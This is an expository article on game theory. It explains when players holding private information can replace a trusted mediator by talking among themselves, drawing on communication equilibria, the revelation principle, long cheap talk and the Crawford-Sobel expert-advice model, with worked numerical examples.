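# Replacing a mediator with direct talk among agents who hold private information

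## What a mediator does and what it means to replace one

In game theory, a mediator is a trusted outside party that helps people coordinate when each knows something the others do not. The mediator takes a confidential report from each participant, chooses a joint plan, often with the help of a lottery, and tells each participant only their own part. Participants can lie in their reports or ignore the advice, so a plan works only if it is in each participant's interest to report honestly and follow it when the others do.

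The economist Robert Aumann introduced a version of this idea in 1974 for situations without private information. In the 1980s Roger Myerson and Françoise Forges extended it to people who hold private information, and found a simple description of all the outcomes that self-interested people can achieve by communicating. That description assumes a mediator, but most conversations, such as a buyer haggling with a seller or a president consulting her advisers, don't have one. So other researchers have studied when the participants can reach the same outcomes by talking among themselves, using messages that don't directly affect anyone's payoff and that nobody can check.

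### Private information and free messages

The usual model is the Bayesian game. Each player privately learns a *type*, which represents whatever that player alone knows, such as a firm's costs or a juror's reading of the evidence. All players then choose actions simultaneously, and each player's payoff depends on everyone's types and actions. The probabilities of the types are common knowledge, so a player who knows her own type can work out how likely the others' types are. Most of the theory, including *Implementation of Communication Equilibria by Correlated Cheap Talk* (Vida and Forges, 2011), assumes finitely many types and actions.

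A strategy specifies what a player does for each type she might have. A set of strategies, one for each player, is a Nash equilibrium if no player can raise her average payoff by changing only her own strategy.

In a basic Bayesian game, players cannot communicate before acting. Cheap talk adds messages that don't directly affect payoffs, bind no one and can't be verified, so a listener has to judge a message by what the speaker would gain from sending it. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4* of an MIT course, notes that every cheap-talk game has a babbling equilibrium, in which the messages carry no information. If the listener ignores the messages, the speaker may as well choose them at random, and if they are random, the listener is right to ignore them. Every equilibrium is uninformative when one side's gain is always the other's loss, or when the speaker wants the same action from the listener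 whatever the truth is.

### Correlated equilibrium

A mediator can be useful even when there are no types to report. Myerson, in *Bayesian equilibrium and incentive-compatibility*, works through a two-player game adapted from Aumann. With the actions renamed, the payoffs (player 1's first) are these:

| | Player 2: left | Player 2: right |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: up** | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1: down** | 4, 4 | 1, 5 |

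Player 1 prefers up-left and player 2 prefers down-right, and both outcomes are Nash equilibria. In a third equilibrium, each player chooses each action with probability one half and earns 2.5 on average. Down-left would give them 4 each, but it is not an equilibrium because player 1 would switch to up and get 5. If the two agree to toss a coin in public and play up-left on heads and down-right on tails, they earn 3 each on average, and neither has a reason to break the agreement after seeing the result.

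A mediator does better than the coin. Suppose it picks up-left, down-left or down-right with probability one third each, then tells player 1 only "up" or "down" and player 2 only "left" or "right". If player 1 hears "up", he knows that player 2 has heard "left", so up is his best move. If he hears "down", he thinks it equally likely that player 2 has heard "left" or "right". His expected payoff is then (4 + 1)/2 = 2.5 from going down and (5 + 0)/2 = 2.5 from going up, so he has no reason to disobey. Player 2's position is symmetric. Each player's average payoff is 3.33, and according to Myerson, no correlated equilibrium gives the two players a higher equal payoff.

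A *correlated equilibrium* is any lottery over joint actions in which each player, told only her own part of the draw, does best to play it if the others play theirs. The gain over the public coin comes from the players not knowing each other's parts. Player 1 goes down, and sometimes lets player 2 have the good outcome, because he can't tell whether he could exploit this draw.

### Communication equilibrium

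Once players have types, a good plan will usually depend on them, so someone has to learn them. Milchtaich (2013), in *Implementability of Correlated and Communication Equilibrium Outcomes in Incomplete Information Games*, distinguishes correlated from communication equilibrium by the direction of the messages. In a correlated equilibrium, messages go only from the mechanism to the players. In a *communication equilibrium*, the players also report their types to the mechanism, and truthful reporting has to be in their interest.

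Vida and Forges describe the procedure in five steps. The players learn their types. Each player privately reports a type to the mediator, truthfully or not. The mediator draws a profile of actions (one for each player) from a lottery that depends on the reports. It then privately tells each player that player's own action. Finally, the players choose whatever actions they like and receive their payoffs.

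Write $\mu(a \mid t)$ for the probability that the mediator draws the action profile $a$ after the reports $t$. Write $p(t_{-i} \mid t_i)$ for the probability that player $i$, whose type is $t_i$, attaches to the other players' types being $t_{-i}$, and $u_i$ for her payoff. Gerardi and Myerson (2005), in *Sequential Equilibria in Bayesian Games with Communication*, define a communication equilibrium as a rule $\mu$ that satisfies

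$$\sum_{t_{-i}}\sum_{a} p(t_{-i}\mid t_i)\,\mu(a\mid t_i,t_{-i})\,u_i(t,a)\;\ge\;\sum_{t_{-i}}\sum_{a} p(t_{-i}\mid t_i)\,\mu(a\mid t_i',t_{-i})\,u_i\big(t,(\delta_i(a_i),a_{-i})\big)$$

for every player $i$, every true type $t_i$, every type $t_i'$ she might report, and every rule $\delta_i$ by which she might turn the recommended action into another one. On the left is what she earns by reporting truthfully and obeying. On the right is what she earns by reporting $t_i'$ and then playing $\delta_i(a_i)$ when the mediator says $a_i$.

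If $t_i' = t_i$, the right-hand side describes disobedience after an honest report. If $\delta_i$ leaves every action unchanged, it describes a lie followed by obedience. The inequality must also cover the combination, because an agent can gain from lying and disobeying together even when it gains from neither alone. For example, a firm might overstate its costs so that the mediator tells its rival to hold back, then ignore its own instruction to produce little. Lying and obeying might gain it nothing, since it would produce little too. Disobeying after an honest report might also gain it nothing, since its rival would be at full output. Doing both could be very profitable, because the firm would produce more while its rival held back.

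The game specifies the probabilities $p$ and the payoffs $u_i$, so the only unknowns in the inequality are the numbers $\mu(a \mid t)$. Each is multiplied by a constant, so the condition is linear. *Unmediated Communication in Games with Complete and Incomplete Information* (Gerardi, 2000) describes the set of communication equilibria as a convex polyhedron, a solid with flat faces in which any weighted average of two acceptable plans is also acceptable. A player's expected payoff is also linear in the unknowns. Finding the best plan for a given player, or for any weighted sum of the players' payoffs, therefore means maximising a linear quantity under linear constraints. This is a linear programme, which computers solve routinely.

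### The adviser and the decision maker

A small game makes the machinery concrete. An adviser knows whether his type is a or b, each of which has probability one half. A decision maker, who doesn't know the type, picks x, y or z. The payoffs (the adviser's first) are:

| Adviser's type | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | 2, 3 | 0, 2 | −1, 0 |
| **b** | 1, 0 | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |

The game is Myerson's. The blog post *An Example Where Imperfect Message Transmission Helps* (2007) takes these payoffs from his handbook chapter, evidently *Communication, correlated equilibria and incentive compatibility* (Myerson, 1994).

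The decision maker does best with x when the adviser's type is a and with z when it is b, and y is a tolerable compromise in both cases. With no information, she expects 1.5 from x, 2 from y and 1.5 from z, so she picks y. If she knew the type, she would get 3 every time. Type a also wants x, but type b wants y and most wants to avoid z, which she would choose if she knew his type. If she believed whatever the adviser said, type b would get 0 by being honest and 1 by posing as a. Plain talk is therefore worthless here, and her expected payoff stays at 2.

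Now put a mediator between them, who hears the adviser's report and recommends an action to the decision maker with these probabilities:

| Report | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| **b** | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

With the adviser, type a earns 2/3 × 2 + 1/3 × 0 = 4/3 by telling the truth and 2/3 × 0 + 1/3 × (−1) = −1/3 by claiming to be b, so he prefers to tell the truth. Type b earns 2/3 × 2 + 1/3 × 0 = 4/3 by telling the truth and 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 2 = 4/3 by claiming to be a, so he is indifferent. His indifference is enough for a communication equilibrium, since he doesn't gain by lying.

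The decision maker hears x only after a report of a, and z only after a report of b, so in both cases she knows the type and would choose the recommended action anyway. The probability that the type is a and she hears y is 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6, and the probability that the type is b and she hears y is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. On hearing y, she therefore assigns probability 2/3 to b. Her expected payoff is then 1 from x and 2 from either y or z, so she is again indifferent and follows the recommendation.

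Her average payoff is 2/3 × 3 + 1/3 × 2 = 8/3 when the type is a and 2/3 × 2 + 1/3 × 3 = 7/3 when it is b. Her overall average is 2.5, halfway between what she gets with no talk and what she gets when she knows everything.

The plan's fractions come from the two ties. Let $y_a$ and $y_b$ be the probabilities of recommending y after each report, with x as the only alternative after a and z as the only alternative after b. Type b tells the truth if $2y_b \ge (1-y_a) + 2y_a$, or $y_b \ge (1+y_a)/2$. The decision maker follows a recommendation of y rather than switching to z if $2(y_a+y_b) \ge 3y_b$, or $y_a \ge y_b/2$. Together, the two conditions require $y_a$ to be at least 1/3 and $y_b$ to be at least 2/3. Her payoff is $3 - (y_a+y_b)/2$, so she does best at these minimum values, where she gets 2.5. Letting the mediator sometimes recommend z after a, or x after b, does not raise this maximum.

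The compromise action y rewards type b for reporting honestly. The mediator must also recommend y often enough when the adviser is type a that the decision maker, on hearing it, isn't too sure she faces type b. Type b still earns only 4/3 under this arrangement, whereas with no talk he would get y for certain and earn 2. He can't avoid this loss by refusing to take part, because Vida and Forges treat non-participation as sending some fixed report and ignoring the advice, which the inequality already covers. Averaged over both types, the adviser earns 4/3 instead of 1.

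Myerson used this game to show that an unreliable channel can do part of a mediator's work. Suppose the adviser can send a carrier pigeon that gets through only half the time. In one equilibrium, type a sends the pigeon and type b does not; the decision maker plays x if it arrives and y if it doesn't. If no pigeon arrives, she learns little, because it may have died on the way. She earns 2.25 on average, less than with the mediator, and the adviser earns 1.5, more than with the mediator. Which plan is best depends on whose payoff the linear programme maximises. Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007), in *Noisy talk*, trace the pigeon example to Myerson's 1991 textbook and know of no earlier discussion of how noise can improve communication.

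### Why no cleverer system does better

The mediator just described takes one report from each agent and sends each agent one recommendation. By the *revelation principle*, longer exchanges or additional intermediaries would not make any new outcomes possible. For any system of communication and any Nash equilibrium of the game played with it, the resulting outcome (the lottery over actions for each profile of types) is a communication equilibrium, so this mediator can produce it too.

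To prove this, we take the elaborate system and its equilibrium and build a mediator that asks each player for her type, privately simulates what every player would have said and heard in that system, and tells each player the action she would have taken. If a player could gain by lying to this mediator, disobeying it, or both, she could also have gained in the original system by imitating the type she reported and changing her final action in the same way. That is impossible, because she was in equilibrium there. In the pigeon example, the equivalent mediator recommends y after a report of b, and tosses a coin between x and y after a report of a.

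According to *The Revelation Principle in Multistage Games* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2021), economists developed the revelation principle through the 1970s, and Myerson gave it its most general form for one-shot games in 1982. Forges extended it in 1986 to games with several stages, and both results are for Nash equilibrium. *Multistage Games with Communication* (Myerson, 1986) studied the same kind of game under a stricter standard of rationality than Nash equilibrium.

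The principle also implies that direct talk can't achieve more than a mediator can. A conversation without a mediator is itself a system of communication, so whatever the players can reach by talking directly is a communication equilibrium. The open question is how close direct talk can come to what a mediator can achieve.

### The three jobs

To replace the mediator, someone else must collect the agents' types without revealing them, draw the lottery, and deliver each recommendation in private.

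In the adviser game, the mediator must collect the report confidentially. If the decision maker could read the report, she would play x after "a" and z after "b", and type b would start reporting "a".

It also needs someone neutral to draw the lottery. If the adviser drew it himself and announced the result, type b would always announce y instead of z, and type a would always announce x. The decision maker would then know that y came from type b and would respond with z. A lottery can be necessary even when the plan itself involves no chance. Milchtaich discusses a three-player example, due to Gerardi, in which the plan assigns a single action to every possible combination of types. One combination of two players' types cannot occur. A mediator who hears it knows that somebody has lied but can't tell who, and no fixed response to the reports keeps everyone honest, though a random one does.

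Private delivery matters when more than one player has to act. In Aumann's game, a player 1 who is told "down" and overhears "left" will go up to get 5 instead of 4. The plan then fails, even though nobody has lied and the lottery was fair.

A mediator does not have to do all of these jobs. Gerardi explains that the mediator designed by Lehrer and Sorin (1997) uses no lottery and sends no private messages. The players supply the randomness in their confidential messages, the mediator applies a fixed rule to those messages and publicly announces the result, and each player acts on the announcement and her own message. The mediator still has to receive the messages in confidence.

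### Why do without one

The most obvious reason to replace a mediator is that it must keep reports secret, and the players must trust it to do so. In the adviser game, a mediator who has heard "a" and drawn y knows that x would give the decision maker a payoff of 3, while y gives her 2. She would therefore pay to see the report. If type b suspects that the mediator sells reports, he reports a, and the plan fails even if the mediator never sells one.

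Gerardi points out that a machine acting as mediator would still need somebody impartial to program it, because each player would write the program in his or her own favour.

Vida and Forges observe that the mediator in a communication equilibrium learns all of every player's private information. People may object to this loss of privacy even if they trust the mediator to run the plan faithfully. Vida and Forges consider plain conversation more natural and better at protecting privacy.

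Gerardi also has a more theoretical motive. Economists like communication equilibria because a handful of linear inequalities describes them all. If people can reach the same outcomes without a mediator, economists can keep using those inequalities for situations without one. If not, some outcomes that satisfy the inequalities can't be reached in those situations.

### What counts as a replacement

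A *cheap-talk extension* of a game adds a phase of conversation before the game, in which the players exchange messages only with each other. In Gerardi's version, the rules of the conversation specify who may speak at each step, who hears it, and which messages are available. Some messages may be public and others private between two players. Gerardi lets the conversation run for a finite number of steps, while Vida and Forges set no deadline in advance. After the conversation ends, the players choose their actions as in the original game.

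A cheap-talk extension *implements* a communication equilibrium if some equilibrium of the extension reproduces the mediator's exact distribution of actions for every profile of types. A conversation between the adviser and the decision maker that gave her 2.5 on average would qualify only if she also played x with probability exactly 2/3 when the type is a, and matched the other probabilities in the table. Some results establish only *epsilon-implementation*, in which a player may be able to gain by deviating, but never by more than a small amount epsilon. Implementation requires only that a suitable equilibrium exist. It does not ensure that the players reach that equilibrium instead of the babbling equilibrium, which the same extension always has too.

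Because a conversation unfolds over time, the choice of equilibrium concept also matters. A Nash equilibrium can rest on threats that nobody would carry out. For example, players might follow the rules of a conversation because a garbled message would trigger a response that ruins everyone, including the culprit. If nobody garbles a message, the response is never triggered, so Nash equilibrium doesn't require it to be optimal. *Sequential equilibrium*, which David Kreps and Robert Wilson introduced in 1982, requires each player to act optimally at every point, including points that are never reached in equilibrium, and to hold consistent beliefs there about what has happened. Roughly, beliefs are consistent if they are the limit of those a player would form if everybody occasionally made mistakes, as those mistakes became ever rarer.

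With a mediator in a one-shot game, the stricter standard often changes nothing. Gerardi and Myerson show that if every combination of types has positive probability, an honest player hears only recommendations that the plan would produce when everyone follows it, so she never has to act after an unforeseen event. When some combinations are impossible, they find communication equilibria that no sequential equilibrium can achieve. Sugaya and Wolitzky show that in games with several stages, the revelation principle itself can fail under this standard. Direct talk makes unforeseen events far more common. In a long exchange of messages, a player can contradict herself, contradict someone else, speak out of turn or accuse an innocent party of cheating, and the others need a response to each that they would be willing to carry out.

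## What two players can reach by talking

When two players talk to each other, both know every message that has passed between them. A mediator can tell player 1 to play "down" without player 2 finding out, but player 2 can't give player 1 that instruction without knowing it, and nobody else is there to pass it on. This makes two the hardest number of players for replacing a mediator. Vida and Forges report that researchers have found partial or complete replacements in games with at least three players. Two players cannot, in general, replace the mediator without extra help, such as cryptography or private signals they observed before the conversation.

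### Two players without types

In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other, and each chooses whether to swerve or go straight. The payoffs (driver 1's first) are:

| | Driver 2: swerve | Driver 2: straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Driver 1: swerve** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **Driver 1: straight** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

In two of the Nash equilibria, one driver swerves and the other goes straight, for a total payoff of 9. In the third, each driver swerves with probability 2/3. Swerving then earns 2/3 × 6 + 1/3 × 2 = 14/3 on average and going straight earns 2/3 × 7 = 14/3, so neither driver has a reason to change, and the average total is 28/3, or about 9.33.

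A mediator who draws evenly from the three cells without a crash gives each driver 5 on average, for a total of 10. A driver who hears "straight" knows that the other will swerve, so he gets 7 by obeying and 6 by disobeying. A driver who hears "swerve" thinks the other is equally likely to swerve or go straight, so he expects (6 + 2)/2 = 4 from obeying and (7 + 0)/2 = 3.5 from disobeying. Because drivers strictly prefer to obey in both cases, the mediator can recommend more often that both swerve. If it does so half the time and picks each of the other two cells a quarter of the time, the total rises to 10.5 and a driver who hears "swerve" is indifferent between obeying and disobeying.

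Now suppose the drivers can instead talk for as long as they like. After any conversation, both know everything that was said, and neither has private information about what the other will do next, so any remaining randomness in their choices is independent. Each driver's choice must also be a best reply to the other's, so they play a Nash equilibrium of the original game. The equilibrium can depend on the conversation, so the overall result is an average of Nash equilibria, weighted by the probability of each conversation. Vida and Forges state as a general result that two players without types can reach only mixtures of Nash equilibria by talking.

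In Chicken, the best total in that set is 28/3, which the drivers can get without talking. The same limit applies to Aumann's game from the previous section. The players there can't get a higher total by talking than the 3 each they got with the public coin, so they can't reach the mediator's 3.33 each.

### Tossing a coin by conversation

Two players can choose an equilibrium at random by talking, even if neither trusts the other to toss a coin. Each privately picks 0 or 1 with equal probability, and they announce their numbers simultaneously. They play one equilibrium if the sum is even and another if it is odd. Forges (2019), in *Games with incomplete information*, traces the method to Aumann, Michael Maschler and Richard Stearns, who described it in 1968 in reports for the US disarmament agency.

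This is a *jointly controlled lottery*. If one player's number is equally likely to be odd or even, so is the sum, whatever the other player does. Neither player can therefore improve his chances by cheating. For odds of one in three, each player can announce 0, 1 or 2, and they use the remainder when the sum is divided by 3. Other odds work in a similar way.

The players must announce their numbers simultaneously, because a player who spoke second could hear the first number and then pick the result he wanted. Forges recalls Aumann and Hart's remark that, for this reason, such an exchange is not "polite talk". The lottery can fully replace the mediator as a source of randomness, but both players see the outcome.

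### Revealing a type little by little

If one player has private information, talk can also change what the other believes. Suppose a decision maker thinks her adviser is equally likely to be type a or type b. The adviser says "probably a" with probability 3/4 if his type is a and with probability 1/4 if it is b; otherwise he says "probably b". She then assigns probability 3/4 to type a after the first message and 1/4 after the second. These beliefs average to her original 1/2. Under Bayes' rule, the beliefs always average to the original one when each is weighted by the probability of its message. Conversely, an adviser who randomises in the right way can produce any set of beliefs that averages to the original one.

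The adviser must also be willing to randomise. A type who sometimes sends one message and sometimes another has to expect the same payoff from both, or he would always send the better one.

Aumann and Hart (2003) used these two facts in *Long Cheap Talk* to characterise the equilibrium payoffs of every two-person game in which one side is better informed and the players can talk for as long as they want. The method builds on a theorem that Hart proved in 1985 for infinitely repeated games. It is easiest to follow when the adviser has two possible types, a and b, and only the decision maker acts. Let $p$ be the decision maker's probability that the type is a, and let $A$ and $B$ be the payoffs that types a and b can expect from this point in the conversation.

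Both players may speak at once in each round, but we can treat the adviser's message as coming first. It may change $p$, though not on average. It doesn't change $A$ or $B$, because a type who sends several messages must expect the same payoff from each. The decision maker's message can't change $p$, because she knows nothing about the type that the adviser doesn't. But it can help decide how the conversation continues, as in a jointly controlled lottery, and thereby change $A$ and $B$, again not on average.

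A type who would never send a particular message may expect a lower payoff from it than from the messages he does send. Forges explains that Hart handled this by assigning that type a fictitious payoff, so that $A$ and $B$ stay constant in this case too. The fictitious payoff must be at least what the type would really get after sending the message.

At the end, the decision maker chooses an action that is best for her given $p$, and $A$ and $B$ must be the payoffs that this action gives the two types. If she has ruled out a type, its payoff can be fictitious. A combination of payoffs is an equilibrium of the long conversation exactly when a path of such steps leads from it to endings of this kind. This path is called a *dimartingale*. A martingale is a random quantity whose expected next value always equals its present value, and a dimartingale consists of two martingales that change alternately.

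### Why more rounds can help

A made-up game shows what a longer conversation can add. An analyst knows whether a mine holds gold. An investor thinks the chances are even, and can buy none of the mine, a quarter, a half, three quarters or all of it. Her loss is the square of the gap between her share and the truth (1 for gold, 0 for no gold), so she buys the share closest to her probability of gold. The analyst's payoffs, which have no deeper story behind them, are:

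| What the analyst knows | None | 1/4 | 1/2 | 3/4 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gold** | 0 | 4 | 1 | 6 | 2 |
| **No gold** | 2 | 4 | 0 | 6 | 0 |

If the analyst says nothing useful, the investor buys half and he gets 1 or 0, depending on whether there is gold. If he tells the truth, he gets 2 in either case. He would much prefer her to buy a quarter or three quarters, but one message can't lead to a quarter and another to three quarters, since he would always send the one that leads to three quarters. The investor can randomise when she is indifferent between two shares, which creates a few more equilibria. None of them gives the analyst more than 10/3 if there is gold, or 3 if there isn't.

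With a longer conversation, he can get 4 in both cases. He starts by saying "promising" with probability 3/4 if there is gold and 1/4 if there isn't, and "doubtful" otherwise. After "doubtful", the investor's probability of gold is 1/4, so she buys a quarter and he gets 4. After "promising", her probability is 3/4, and they hold a jointly controlled lottery with even odds. In one outcome, she buys three quarters straight away and he gets 6. In the other, he tells her whether there is gold and she buys all or nothing, which gets him 2 if he tells the truth and 0 if he lies.

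"Promising" is thus worth (6 + 2)/2 = 4, the same as "doubtful", so the analyst is willing to randomise as the plan requires. The lottery can lower the value of "promising" to this level only because there is still information to reveal afterwards. Forges published a game with the same property in 1984. Whatever his type, the informed player got more from signalling twice, with a lottery in between, than he could from any single message.

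Vijay Krishna and John Morgan (2004) found that the same pattern helps in the best-known model of expert advice, by Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel. An expert knows a number, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The decision maker wants her action to match the number, and the expert wants it to be higher by a fixed amount. Each loses the square of the distance between her action and the one he or she wants. If the expert wants 0.1 more and can send only one message, the most he can credibly say is whether the number is above or below 0.3. She then picks 0.65 if it is above and 0.15 if it is below.

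In a three-stage conversation of the kind that Krishna and Morgan studied, the expert first says whether the number is below 0.2. If he says it is, she picks 0.1. If not, they hold a lottery. With probability 5/9 he then says whether the number is below 0.4, and she picks 0.3 if it is and 0.7 if it isn't. With probability 4/9 he says nothing more and she picks 0.6. An expert whose number is exactly 0.2 would like her to pick 0.3. If he says "below", his squared error is 0.2² = 0.04. If he says "above", it is zero when he gets to speak again and 0.3² = 0.09 when he doesn't, so it also averages 0.04. The risk that she will pick 0.6 keeps an expert with a lower number from claiming a higher one. Vida and Forges note that three stages make both players better off, though the gain here is small, with her average squared error falling from about 0.0308 to 0.03.

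### Conversations without a deadline

Some equilibria can be reached only if the conversation has no fixed limit on its length. Aumann and Hart illustrated this geometrically in 1986 with what they called the "four frogs". Suppose the adviser's payoff is a single number and talk can end at only four combinations of belief and payoff: belief 1/5 with payoff 2, 3/5 with 1, 4/5 with 3, and 2/5 with 4.

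Start at belief 2/5 and payoff 2:

1. The adviser's message moves the belief to 1/5, where talk ends, or to 3/5.
2. From 3/5, a lottery moves the payoff to 1, where talk ends, or to 3.
3. Another message moves the belief to 4/5, where talk ends, or back to 2/5.
4. A final lottery moves the payoff to 4, where talk ends, or back to 2, and the cycle begins again.

Both outcomes of every step are equally likely, so each step preserves the average belief and payoff, and talk takes two steps on average. But the players can't agree to stop after, say, a hundred steps, because the last step would have to lead only to endings. Each step changes either the belief or the payoff but not both, so those endings would have to share a belief or a payoff, and no two of the four endings do.

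Forges constructed a game that produces this pattern, and in 1986 Aumann suggested that she give the types and actions a concrete meaning. The resulting example, published in 1990, is a job interview in which the employer makes the decision. The candidate's type is his taste for varied tasks, whereas most such models use high or low ability. Whatever his type, the candidate gets a much better payoff from a conversation without a deadline than from one with any fixed number of rounds. In a 2002 variant by Robert Simon, one equilibrium without a deadline gives both sides a higher expected payoff, before the candidate learns his type, than any equilibrium with a deadline.

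In these examples the conversation ends after finitely many rounds. The theorem also allows for talk that never ends, but Forges knows of no game that illustrates this. She also points out that in the job-market game a mediator can do things that the players can't do even with unlimited talk.

### The adviser game again

In the adviser game of the previous section, the mediator raised the decision maker's average payoff from 2 to 2.5. Talk can't raise it above 2, however long it lasts.

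With only one round of talk, the outcome is the same as if the adviser had babbled. As the decision maker becomes more confident that the type is a, her best response goes from z (when $p$ is below 1/3) to y and then to x (when $p$ is above 2/3). At 1/3 and 2/3 she may randomise between the two neighbouring actions. Type a gets −1 from z, 0 from y and 2 from x, so he prefers responses closer to x. If two messages led to different responses, he would only send the one that led closer to x. The other message could then come only from type b, so she would recognise him and choose z, which gives him 0. Type b would get more by sending type a's message, so he would send that instead. All messages must therefore lead to the same response, which is y because her beliefs average to one half.

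This argument does not carry over directly to longer talk. If the players can hold a lottery or go on talking after a message, type a may expect the same payoff from two messages that lead to different responses. He can then be willing to send both, in which case neither message gives type b away. But Aumann and Hart's characterisation settles the matter. Consider the quantity

$$h=\left(p-\tfrac12\right)(2A+3B-6).$$

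At the start $p$ is one half, so $h$ is 0. The adviser's messages change only the first bracket and the lotteries change only the second. The bracket that changes keeps its average, so $h$ keeps its average too, and it must still average 0 when the decision maker acts. These are the possible endings:

| Her action | $p$ | $A$ | $B$ | $2A+3B-6$ | $h$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **x** | at least 2/3 | 2 | at least 1 | at least 1 | positive |
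| **y** | 1/3 to 2/3 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| **z** | at most 1/3 | at most 2 | 0 | at most −2 | positive |

The inequalities for $A$ and $B$ allow for fictitious payoffs. When a message rules out type a, he keeps the payoff he could expect just before it, which can't exceed 2 because no action pays him more. If she randomises between y and a neighbour, $h$ is again positive. So $h$ is never negative at the end, and since it averages 0, it must be 0 every time. She therefore always chooses y. The argument holds for any number of rounds and for talk without a deadline.

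The mediator's plan fails this test. To keep the average of $A$ constant, type a would need a fictitious payoff of 4 after z, but he can get at most 2 in the game. In a conversation, type a can imitate type b until b is about to reveal his type and then change course, whereas with the mediator he makes a single report that he cannot revise.

### When two players don't need a mediator

In *The Value of Mediation in Long Cheap Talk*, Arieli, Geffner and Tennenholtz (2023) studied games in which an informed sender talks with a receiver and only the receiver acts, as in the adviser game. They proved that if the receiver has only two actions, a mediator can't raise either player's best equilibrium payoff above what the two can reach by talking.

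When the receiver has only two actions, a sender can only want one to be more likely than the other, so a mediator can do little more than separate the types who prefer one action from those who prefer the other. If the receiver does well enough by following the sender's wishes, the sender can simply say which action he wants. Otherwise, even a mediator can't convey any useful information. A mediator can still matter to an outsider, because it can lead the receiver to choose an action in a state where talk never would.

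The result can fail with three actions. In an example from Arieli and colleagues, the sender has three equally likely types, numbered 0, 1 and 2. He gets 1 if the action matches his number and 0 otherwise. The receiver gets 1 if the action is the next number up, with 0 following 2. A mediator who tosses a coin to choose between the sender's preferred action and the receiver's gives each of them an expected payoff of one half.

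In any equilibrium of direct talk, the sender and receiver earn the same payoff. If the sender earned less than the receiver, he could talk as if his number were one lower and get what she had been getting. If the receiver earned less, she could add one to whatever action she had planned and get what he had been getting. Arieli and colleagues show that this common payoff is always below one half.

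They believed this to be the first finite game in which a mediator makes both players better off than any amount of talk could. By the argument above, a mediator also does this in Myerson's much older adviser game, which has only two types, if the adviser's payoff is averaged over those types.

### Private information on both sides

So far only one player has had private information. When both do, each risks revealing too much before the other has said anything. *Cheap-Talk with Incomplete Information on Both Sides* (Amitai, 1996) extends the characterisation to this case. The two halves of a round can no longer be treated separately, because each player's message changes both what the other believes about him and what the other can expect to earn. Amitai requires that every message a player is willing to send give him the same expected payoff, averaged over what the other might say.

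The size of the vocabulary matters when both players are informed, because while one player spells out a long message over several rounds, the other may learn part of it before revealing his own type. When only one player is informed, two different messages are enough, since the players can spell out anything longer.

Amitai's example has two players with three equally likely types each. Each player has to name the other's type. If both are right, they get 1 each. If their types are the same and only one player is right, that player gets 3 and the other loses 3. Otherwise, both get 0.

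With at least three messages, the players can announce their types at the same time and then act on what they hear. A player who lies gets 3 if the types are the same, which happens one time in three, and 0 otherwise. He averages 1, so he gains nothing by lying.

A player with only two messages cannot reveal in a single round which of three types he is. One of the players will therefore learn something about the other before he has finished revealing his own type. Suppose he is type 1 and now thinks the probability that the other is also type 1 is greater than one in three. If he then misleads the other, he gets 3 with that probability, which averages more than 1, so he will lie and the honest exchange breaks down. Amitai shows that for every whole number from two upwards, some game has an equilibrium that needs at least that many different messages, however many rounds the players have.

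## How much is lost without the mediator

In Myerson's adviser game, the decision maker earns 2.5 with a mediator and 2 without one, however long she and the adviser talk. In some other games, direct talk achieves everything a mediator could, and in others even a mediator can't get anyone to reveal anything. Economists can calculate the loss exactly in the model of expert advice that Crawford and Sobel published in 1982.

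### A biased expert

In the previous section's example of this model, the expert wanted an action 0.1 higher than the decision maker did. This gap is his bias, $b$. If his number is $\theta$ and she picks action $a$, she loses $(a-\theta)^2$ and he loses $(a-\theta-b)^2$.

The expert can credibly say only which of several intervals his number lies in, because if she believed an exact number, he would add $b$ to it. She then picks the midpoint of the interval he names, and the result is called a *partition equilibrium*. An expert whose number lies on the boundary between two intervals must be indifferent between their midpoints, so the action he wants must be halfway between them. This makes each interval $4b$ longer than the one below it. If the bias is 0.2, the expert says whether his number is below or above 0.1, and she picks 0.05 or 0.55. An expert at exactly 0.1 wants 0.3, which is halfway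 between the two.

Because the intervals grow, only a limited number fit between 0 and 1. Jain and Roy (2026), in *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice*, show that $j$ intervals fit only if $b$ is less than $1/(2j(j-1))$. Two intervals need a bias below 1/4, three need one below 1/12, and four need one below 1/24. With a bias of 1/4 or more, a single round of talk conveys nothing. The decision maker's average payoff with $j$ intervals is

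$$-\frac{1}{12j^2}-\frac{(j^2-1)\,b^2}{3}.$$

The decision maker does best with as many intervals as equilibrium allows. So does the expert, because the expert's average loss is always $b^2$ more than the decision maker's. Babbling is also an equilibrium at every bias, so the figures below assume that the two coordinate on the most informative equilibrium.

### Why a mediator adds noise

With a bias of 0.2, one round of talk gives the decision maker an average payoff of about −0.061. With no information, she would always pick 0.5 and get about −0.083.

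A mediator can do better by asking the expert whether his number is above or below 0.2. If he says "below", the mediator recommends 0.2. If he says "above", the mediator recommends 0.6 with probability 15/16 and 0.2 with probability 1/16. An expert whose number is exactly 0.2 wants 0.4, which is halfway between the two actions, so he is indifferent between the two answers. Experts with lower numbers prefer to say "below", and those with higher numbers prefer "above".

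The decision maker is also willing to obey. If she hears 0.6, the number is between 0.2 and 1 and averages 0.6. If she hears 0.2, the number is usually below 0.2 but occasionally above it, and the average is exactly 0.2. One round of talk raises her payoff to about −0.053, giving her three quarters of the improvement that the mediator makes possible.

The noise helps because it makes more experts willing to report a low number. In direct talk, an expert who admits to a low number gets an action of 0.05, but even an expert whose number is 0 wants 0.2, so only experts with numbers below 0.1 will admit to it. The mediator mixes a few high numbers in with the low ones, which raises the decision maker's response to a low report to 0.2 and makes experts with numbers up to 0.2 willing to send one. She makes a large mistake when a high number is reported to her as low, but this happens only one time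 in twenty. The expert can't add this noise himself, because an expert whose number is 0.9 would never choose to send the low message.

### The most a mediator can achieve

Jain and Roy cite a 2009 paper by Goltsman, Hörner, Pavlov and Squintani for the result that no mediator can give the decision maker more than $-b(1-b)/3$ when the bias $b$ is at most 1/2. The plan above reaches this limit, since −0.2 × 0.8 / 3 is about −0.053.

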